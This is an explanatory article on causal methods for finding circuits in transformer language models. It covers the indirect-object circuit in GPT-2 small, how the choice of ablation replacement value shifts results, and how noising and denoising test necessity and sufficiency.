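# Causal criteria for finding circuits in neural networks: ablation, necessity and redundancy

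## Model components, circuits and a standard example

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, and training sets the parameters. Nobody writes down the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the network's internal computations. One of its main methods is ablation, in which researchers disable part of the network and observe whether the output changes. They use it to find the parts that produce a particular behaviour and to check that they have found the right ones.

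Inferring a part's role from whether removing it changes the network's answer is harder than it looks. To be precise about this, we need terms for the parts, and it helps to have an example in which people have already worked out by hand what most of the parts do.

### The residual stream and the computation graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability.

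For each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the subject of much of the evidence on ablation, the list has 768 entries. At first it encodes only the token and its position. The layers of the model then act one after another, and each adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the *residual stream*, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Just before a given layer, the stream at position $i$ is

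$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where the first two terms encode the token and its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever the earlier component $c$ added there.

Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head forms a "query" at one position and compares it with the "keys" at that position and each earlier one. This gives each of those positions a weight, and the head copies over a mixture of their "values" in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a word when its weight on that word is large. *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the contents of each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in all. By convention, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

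Because every component adds to the residual stream, its contribution stays there until some later component cancels it. A head in layer 10 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 2 directly. So interpretability researchers draw a transformer as a graph with long-range connections, even though the code runs layer by layer. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that could use its output, so the graph has no loops.

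The architecture only partly determines the graph. As Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the researcher must also choose whether to use whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, single neurons, or a separate node for each component at each token position. This choice greatly affects the size of the search. Conmy and colleagues worked with about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small without separating positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which separates positions and uses three edges into each head (for its query, key and value), counts nearly 600,000 edges in the same model on prompts of about a sentence, and over 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

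Whether a component's effect on the output counts as direct or mediated also depends on which intermediate components the graph contains. The effect is direct when it travels along the component's own edge to the output, and mediated when it works by changing what another component does. A component often has both kinds of effect.

### Circuits, prompt pairs and the logit difference

A *circuit* is a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the source of the standard example, gives this definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses much the same definition but also allows learned features as nodes, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. Both definitions depend mainly on what "responsible" means, and causal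 tests are an attempt to define it precisely.

The behaviour that Wang and colleagues chose is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Given the prompt

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

a competent reader would continue with "Mary". A simple procedure gets this right: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. GPT-2 small is good at the task. Over 100,000 such sentences, which Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

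Their main measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It averages 3.56 for the intact model. Since probabilities are exponential in logits, a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model still assigns the right name only 49% probability on average, because it also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

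Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to most other measures. Some components raise the scores of both names, for instance because a name of some kind should come next, and the subtraction cancels these effects. The logit difference can also be divided among components, because the final logits are weighted sums of the stream's entries at the last position, after a normalisation step that mostly just rescales them. With the scale held fixed, the difference is a sum of one term per component, and each term shows how far that component pushes directly towards "Mary" or towards "John". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can rise because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, and that crude damage to the model can cause the second. They advise checking the two answers separately.

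Most experiments also need a second prompt. The *clean* input elicits the behaviour, and the *corrupted* input is a similar prompt in which the relevant information is different or missing. Researchers run the model on both, then replace some internal values (activations) in one run with those from the other. This changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect.

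If the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John", and swapping activations identifies components that track who the indirect object is. The swap would miss a component that detected only that *some* name had occurred twice, because its activation would be the same in both runs. To find such components too, Wang and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keep the grammar and remove the repetition.

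### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues' published circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They found it by working backwards, looking first for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on. At each step, they swapped in corrupted activations along the chosen connections only. The circuit is easier to follow in the order the model computes it. Five positions matter: the indirect object ("Mary"), the first mention of the subject (the first "John"), the word after that ("went"), the second mention of the subject, and the last word ("to"), where the model makes its prediction.

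| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it does | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" | records that the preceding word was "John" | induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attends to first "John"; signals a repeat and where it was | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | the same signal by another route | S-inhibition heads |
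| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | steers name movers away from "John" | name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | attends to "Mary" and copies it | output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | attends to "Mary" and lowers its score | output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | little, unless the name movers are missing | output |

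The model detects the repeated name in two ways. Duplicate-token heads do it in one step, attending from the second "John" back to the first. The other way uses two heads in sequence. A previous-token head first writes, at the word "went", that the word before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went", because the word before "went" matches the current word. Induction heads are common in language models and usually help to continue a repeated phrase, which here would make "went" more likely after the second "John". In this circuit their output instead points to where "John" first appeared, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

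Some independent evidence supports the link between the two steps. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every pair of heads in GPT-2 small by how well the directions one head writes to line up with the directions the other reads from. The scores use only the model's weights, with no prompts or task. On the key side, head 4.11 scored highest as a writer into every induction head.

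S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) bring the news of the repetition to the last word. They attend from there to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and what they write changes the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in their output: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. They replaced the output of these heads with output from prompts in which each signal was intact, reversed or, for the name, unrelated. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum,

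$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving those heads output from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that came from tampering with the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing the repeated name and leaving its position alone caused less than 8%.

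In the last step, with "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mainly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

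The last two classes fit this account less well. Negative name movers attend as the name movers do but lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues suggested that this might reduce the loss from confident mistakes by making the model less confident. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained head 10.7 more specifically. When earlier components already favour a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. In an IOI sentence, then, the head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers have raised it. Backup name movers contribute little in the intact model and take over when the name movers are removed. Their number depends partly on the choice of threshold, since Wang and colleagues kept the eight unassigned heads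 whose effect exceeded 2%.

The account also contains no MLP blocks, which is a large and acknowledged gap. Removing the first MLP block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the other eleven does little, but removing all eleven together brings the logit difference down to −1.1, so that the model prefers "John". These eleven blocks therefore matter jointly, although the single removals would suggest that they are irrelevant. The effect of removing the first block doesn't establish that it identifies indirect objects. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as part of the model's effective encoding of each word, which almost any task would need.

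### Why such a small and old example

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and was already far behind the leading models when Wang and colleagues studied it. Their account does not carry over unchanged to other models. GPT-2 medium, on a first look, has some heads that act directly on the output without attending to either name. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined three other language models, of about a billion parameters each, and found three different ways of doing the task. Even within GPT-2 small, the circuit varies with which name comes first, according to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026).

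Researchers keep using the example because so many people have examined its heads one by one. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, offers thirteen algorithms for finding circuits, seven of which have so far been validated only on GPT-2 and this task. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the example as an outside check on results from models about a hundred times larger, on the reasoning that earlier work had already established what each head does. When ablating a head in an unfamiliar model shows no effect, researchers can't tell from the test whether the head is idle or the test failed to detect what it does. In GPT-2 small, they can compare the result with an account of the heads that was worked out by hand.

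## Ablation and the choice of replacement value

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on an input, overwrites the component's activation with a chosen value, and lets everything after it recompute. Earlier components keep the values they would have had anyway. Later ones take in the new value, and may react to it in ways the researcher did not intend. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $M_A(x, a)$ for the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$ instead of its usual value $A(x)$. They measure the component's importance by the average loss

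$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L(M_A(x,a),\,M(x))\,\big]$$

where $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's, and the average runs over the inputs of some task.

The formula contains $a$, so a component's importance depends on the replacement value, and the choice can change the conclusion. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post from May 2026, describes a search for the attention head behind one learned feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a one-head circuit. Replacing the output with its average instead raised the activation by 7%.

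These are the main options:

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What it removes | What it leaves | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything the component wrote | nothing | often large |
| Mean | average of $A$ over a reference set | whatever varies across the set | whatever is constant across it | usually smaller, but the average may be a value that never occurs |
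| Resample | $A(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | details of $x$ | what the inputs share, plus details of $x'$ | normal taken alone, though it may clash with the rest of the model |
| Minimal-pair patching | $A$ on a closely matched prompt | the difference between the two prompts | everything the prompts share | usually small |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest $\Delta$ | all information about $x$ | a constant fitted to do the least damage | unrestricted |

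### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero is the easiest replacement value to implement, but it is arbitrary. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Only its position within that range carries information about the input to later layers. The rest is a constant offset that was present throughout training. Replacing the activation with zero removes that offset too, which may break the model on every task.

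*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, compared zeroing with mean replacement on image classifiers and found that zeroing did significantly less damage. A plausible reason is that many units in such networks are at zero for most images, so zero is a normal value for them.

Mean ablation keeps the offset and removes only the part of the activation that changes from input to input. In the glossary's example, it would move the activation by about one unit at most. The researcher still has to choose which inputs to average over, because mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If the set consists of indirect-object sentences with random names, every sentence calls for a name at the end, so a head's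 mean output can still carry the information that a name comes next. A mean over ordinary web text would lose most of that information. Token position also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes a separate mean for each position, using only the reference inputs long enough to reach it.

The mean has a problem of its own when several numbers work together. Suppose two neurons jointly encode an angle $\theta$, with activations

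$$(h_1, h_2) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta).$$

Every input then puts the pair somewhere on a circle of radius 1. If the angles are evenly spread, the mean is $(0,0)$, the centre of the circle, which no input produces and which doesn't correspond to any angle. Zero ablation gives the same point here. A later component that reads the angle never received this value in training, so training hasn't shaped its response to it.

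Such a response can mislead in either direction. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 write-up of a method for testing circuit hypotheses, describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number and happens to predict higher when one irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation makes this component look useful on data where the model's predictions are already too high, while removing it seems to improve the model where they are too low.

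*Causal scrubbing* therefore recommends resampling, which moves the pair of neurons to another point on the circle. The researcher has to copy both values from the same input, because taking $h_1$ from one input and $h_2$ from another could give $(1, 1)$, well outside the circle. Even then, the neurons encode the wrong angle while the rest of the model is still processing the original sentence, so resampling often does more damage than replacing them with their means.

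*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) replaced the activations outside a circuit and measured the circuit's margin, meaning how strongly it preferred the correct one of two labels. When the labels were ordinary words, the margin was 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower with resampling than with mean ablation (a nat is a unit of log-probability), but there was no such gap when they were arbitrary symbols. The resampled prompt has the opposite label half the time, which lowers the margin only if the parts outside the circuit carry evidence about the answer. With word labels, many heads outside the circuit each carried a little of this evidence. The results also depended on the reference prompts. The first version of the experiment resampled from whichever prompt came next and averaged over all label pairs together. Using only reference prompts with the same label pair reversed one result and moved a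 circuit's score in another model from +0.49 to −0.28.

An unnatural activation doesn't necessarily spoil an experiment. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations away from their usual distribution. If the next step turns every negative number into zero, a shift from −1 to −50 changes nothing. The shift is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In the examples they constructed, such a pathway can produce exactly the output the researcher expected and so appear to confirm a wrong hypothesis.

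### Patching between minimal pairs

Taking the replacement value from a corrupted prompt is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". To do so, the model has to handle English, recognise a statement about a location, and identify the landmark. Zeroing a component that contributes to any of these could damage the answer. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language. Activations can be copied from the corrupted prompt into the clean one or the reverse, and the two directions test different things.

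Since most of the text is the same, the copied activation usually fits well with the rest of the model, but it can also still carry information about $x$. Li and Janson call this a *partial* ablation. In a *total* ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the input, as when it is a constant or the activation from another input drawn at random.

Partner prompts are hard to find in practice. They should match the original prompt almost token by token, a person has to design them afresh for each task, and some tasks have no good partner prompt. One automatic alternative is to add random noise to the model's encoding of the words. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this method has fallen out of use, partly because its success depends heavily on the amount of noise. If the noise is only slightly below the level originally used, the model can still recover the right answer.

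### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done *without* the component. They argue that a replacement can lower performance in two ways. It can delete information that later components needed, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" them, by inserting information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that contradicts what the rest of the model has computed and leaves it in a state it was never in during training. Their method keeps the deletion complete and makes the spoofing as small as a constant allows:

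$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L(M_A(x,a),\,M(x))\,\big]$$

The component gets the same value $a^*$ on every input, so this value carries no information about any particular input. No total ablation can give a lower loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement independent of $x$ is an average of the losses that the individual constants would give, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. There is no closed formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

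They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the input either, they attribute all of the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing. By their account, about two thirds of the measured effect of mean-ablating a typical component comes from the replacement value. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of minimal-pair patching, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

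This is a strong argument for optimal ablation as a measure of how much a component's *information* matters, but the method is less suited to other questions. If a component supplies a large fixed offset that the model can't do without, $a^*$ can supply the same offset, and the component will look unimportant. The definition also doesn't restrict $a^*$ to values the component normally takes, so on the circle it could again be a point that never occurs. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value might give the model some information.

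### How far published scores moved

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues listed. The others are:

- the size of the components, for instance whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some;
- whether to put corrupted activations into a clean run or clean ones into a corrupted run;
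- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The measure of success is a further choice. They reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found seven different combinations.

To see how much these choices mattered, they retested published circuits. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had ablated every head outside the circuit, at the positions the circuit specifies, using means over sentences with three unrelated names. This left 87% of the full model's logit difference.

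The published circuit consists of heads joined by particular edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. If only the heads outside the circuit are ablated, the heads inside it can still pass information along edges that the circuit doesn't include. A previous-token head, for example, can still write directly to a name mover. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, which matches the published diagram more closely. The typical score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position.

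The score also depended on how the percentages were averaged. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 2 on both, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their data. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so an average near 100% is a poor guide to how the circuit does on any one sentence.

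Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes argument names in the documentation of Python functions, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. Its discoverers reported that it was right on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. Restricting the test to the token positions they had specified lowered the score sharply, and with edge ablation, mean values gave much better results than resampled ones.

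The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampling, it got 0% right. Every corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled activations pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. When all the model's activations were replaced with their means, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Miller and colleagues did not take the 0% as a refutation, because the original work aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to find the complete circuit.

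The problem has persisted since these 2024 results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided a task's inputs into bands, extracted circuits from each, and found that the circuits had a small advantage on their own band. Under resampling, the advantage was statistically significant in every model tested. Under mean ablation it was significant in none, and it vanished under zero ablation, which brought most of the circuits in the larger models close to total failure. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation.

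### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't have a best circuit until researchers also specify the ablation, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do.

Their clearest case is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the model uses only the token positions from this edge. Because positions are the same for every string, resampling the edge's value from another string preserves the information the model needs, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes that information, so the edge has to be included.

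Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three algorithms for finding circuits. They compared the algorithms' results with the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling, and none fully matched the reference edges. Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges needed under resampling and made all three algorithms work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the earlier failures had come from the mismatch between ablation methods.

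The same applies to indirect object identification. Researchers can use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, or means over similar sentences if they take that as given and want to know how the model predicts one name over the other.

A reader's reply, *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, objected that this makes the choice sound too open, because a clear enough question has a correct ablation. Zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Mean ablation approximates resampling, which approximates the model's expected behaviour over some distribution. With $x$ for the activations inside the circuit, $y$ for those outside it and $f$ for the output, that expected behaviour is $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)]$. Resampling estimates it from one draw of $y$, while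 mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, which equals the expectation when $f$ is linear in $y$. On the circle the two can differ greatly, since mean ablation evaluates $f$ at the centre.

One of the paper's authors largely agreed, replying that this was the point they had been trying to make, but he still saw a use for the mean, because a single resampled prompt biases the model towards one particular wrong output. Much of the apparent arbitrariness does seem to come from vague questions. Asking whether a head is important for the task doesn't determine a replacement value, but it is nearly determined if we ask whether the answer depends on which name the head indicates, given that a name comes next. Even a clear question leaves open which reference prompts to use and how many. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object score kept rising as they averaged over more sentences.

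### Twelve neurons that pass the usual control

An experiment in Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) shows how a vague question can lead to a wrong interpretation even when the experiment includes a control. Yavuz gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers, six for their measured effect on the margin when zeroed and six for their estimated effect. All interventions were at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

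| Neurons | Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | zero | 27% |
| 12 random, from the same layers | zero | 0% |
| 12 selected | values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
| 12 selected | mean over other capital questions | 0% |

The first two rows show the evidence that researchers usually offer for a group of neurons. The group also passed other checks. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%. But replacing the neurons' values with those from a different question, even one with a different correct letter, made almost no difference.

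This is because the neurons' activations varied little between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and their median deviation from the average over the other questions was 0.12, or about 5% as large. This is a real language model's version of the glossary's example of an activation that stays between 100 and 102. Zeroing removes the whole activation, while swapping in another question's values changes only the part that varies. If the effect on the margin is roughly proportional to the change in activation, a swap should have about a twentieth of the effect of zeroing, or around 1% of the margin, which fits the results.

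Comparing the group with random neurons can't detect this, because it changes the neurons but keeps the replacement value at zero. The comparison shows that zeroing these 12 does more harm than zeroing 12 others, which would be true whether they carried the answer or supplied a steady offset that the model needs for any question of this kind. Yavuz's selection method makes the second case more likely than it may seem. It estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by the margin's sensitivity to it, so a neuron with a large, steady activation can score highly without varying. To separate the two cases, the researcher has to keep the same neurons and change the replacement value. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that take two steps to answer, the selected neurons did respond to such swaps.

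Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons matter for how the model picks Paris over Stockholm, but they may still carry other information. All the prompts were two-option questions about capitals, so a swap between them can't reveal anything they have in common. The neurons might help the model detect the format, or encode that the answer should be a letter. The 27% effect is real, and someone studying how the model answers multiple-choice questions in general would have good reason to keep these neurons in the circuit.

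## Necessity and sufficiency of a single component

A researcher can patch between a clean and a corrupted prompt in two directions. One tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and the other tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests often give different results for the same component.

Each test corresponds to half of a definition from philosophy. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, developed David Hume's idea that without the cause, the effect would not have happened. For two distinct events $c$ and $e$, Lewis said that $e$ *depends causally* on $c$ when two statements are true:

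1. If $c$ had occurred, $e$ would have occurred.
2. If $c$ had not occurred, $e$ would not have occurred.

Only one of the two statements needs checking in any particular case. If both events happened, the first statement is already true, and we only need to check whether $e$ would have failed to happen without $c$. If neither happened, the second is already true, and we only need to check whether $c$ would have brought $e$ about.

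Suppose a model prefers the right answer on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the preference disappears. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, gives the component its clean activation, and checks whether the preference returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

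Statements about what would have happened are usually hard to check, partly because it's unclear what else would have been different. On Lewis's standard reading, the past stays as it was until just before the event, one small change occurs, and the laws of nature determine what follows (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). Ablation similarly changes one activation and leaves everything before it alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that a network's computation graph is also a causal graph that fully explains how any input becomes an output. Researchers can therefore run the alternative case and observe the result.

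Lewis held that causal dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, since something else might have produced the effect anyway. A large noising effect is therefore good evidence that a component is a cause, as long as the replacement value didn't itself cause the damage. But a noising effect of zero doesn't show that the component is irrelevant.

### The natural and pure indirect effects

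Lewis's events either happen or don't, whereas a logit difference can fall part of the way, so researchers measure the size of the change. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, take their formulas from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Noising measures the *natural indirect effect* and denoising the *pure indirect effect*:

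$$\text{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

Here $a$ is the clean input, $a'$ is the corrupted input and $M$ is the component, although Li and Janson used $a$ and $M$ for other things. $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ are the component's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs. $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. Its first argument is the model's input, and its second is the component's activation during that run. $Y(a, M(a))$ is therefore the score on an ordinary clean run and $Y(a', M(a'))$ the score on an ordinary corrupted run, and each formula compares an ordinary run with a patched one. The NIE is positive when noising lowers the score, and the PIE is positive when denoising raises it. Researchers usually average both over many prompt pairs.

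"Indirect" describes the effect of the *input*, which reaches the output through the component. A name mover that writes straight to the logits has a direct effect on the output in the sense used earlier for components, but its NIE is still an indirect effect of the input.

These names aren't standard. Judea Pearl, who proposed the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it with the rest of the system on the baseline input $a'$, so it is the quantity called PIE above. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's convention, because noising is more common in practice. Mueller calls the change under noising the "indirect effect".

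The term "activation patching" is just as ambiguous. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, defines it as denoising only, while Mueller describes it as noising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, supports both directions and uses noising by default. It labels them "necessity" and "sufficiency", as Heimersheim and Nanda do.

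*LAWFUL* (2026) tests sufficiency by running the model on an original input and patching in activations from a perturbed one. The label fits the effect under study, which is the model's *response to the perturbation*, though it seems reversed because the procedure is noising if the original counts as clean. If changing a component is enough to break the old answer, the component was necessary for keeping it. To compare results between papers, readers need to know which input the model was running on and which effect the experimenters were trying to explain.

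### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Noising and denoising can disagree about a component because of how later components combine its output with other inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, define three ways in which a component $B$ can depend on the components $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that feed it:

- In an AND gate, $B$ is active only if all of its inputs are.
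- In an OR gate, $B$ is active if at least one of its inputs is.
- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount, so $B = A_1 + A_2 + \dots$

A transformer can produce AND, OR and ADDER gates by adding its inputs and then applying a nonlinear function. Chen and colleagues built a toy model in which two attention heads each add 1 to a total $x$. The model then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives an AND gate, because the output is 1 when both heads are working ($x=2$) and 0 when either is missing ($x=1$). $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ gives an OR gate, because the output is 1 for $x=2$ and $x=1$, and 0 only when both heads are missing. Plain $\text{ReLU}(x)$ gives an ADDER. The heads do nearly the same thing in every version (for the ADDER, one of them adds 1.5), so whether the model needs both depends on the component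 that receives their output.

To see what each test would find, suppose a gate has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the table, the ADDER's output is the average of its inputs instead of the sum that Chen and colleagues use, so that every gate's output goes from 0 to 1.

| Gate | Output | Clean run (1, 1) | One input noised (0, 1) | Corrupted run (0, 0) | One input denoised (1, 0) | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
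|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $\min(1,\, x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The noising effect is the clean output minus the output with one input noised. For the AND gate this is $1-0=1$, because losing either input sets the product to zero. For the OR gate it is $1-1=0$, because the other input is still there. The denoising effect is the output with one input restored minus the corrupted output. For the AND gate this is $0-0=0$, because the other input is still corrupted. For the OR gate it is $1-0=1$, because one restored input is enough.

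A researcher who noises components one at a time, with everything else intact, and keeps those with a clear effect will find the inputs to AND gates but miss the inputs to OR gates. Denoising does the reverse, and both methods find the inputs to ADDER gates. Heimersheim and Nanda made the point about AND and OR gates in 2024, using a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C. They suggested that AND gates could arise where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where redundant heads work in parallel. Chen and colleagues later added the ADDER gate and extended the analysis to circuit-search algorithms.

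The AND and OR rows mirror each other because noising and denoising swap the roles of the clean and corrupted values. An AND gate fails if either input fails, so its failure is the OR of its inputs' failures.

The size of an effect is also a poor measure of a component's contribution. In every row of the table, the whole gate changes the output by 1, but the two noising effects add up to 2 in the AND gate and 0 in the OR gate. Only the ADDER's effects add up to 1. Even in an ADDER, averaging ten inputs would give each one an effect of only 0.1, which could fall below a researcher's cutoff for both noising and denoising.

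Real components can fall between these types. If the output is $\min(1,\, 0.7x_1 + 0.7x_2)$, noising one input lowers it by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, and denoising one raises it by 0.7, from 0 to 0.7. Heimersheim and Nanda expect redundancy to often look like this, with the noising effect reduced but still visible, because backup components usually replace only part of what was lost. The definitions of Chen and colleagues' three gates don't imply their claim that any circuit can be represented as a combination of those gates. None of the three exactly describes this capped sum, or a component that helps in one setting and does harm in another.

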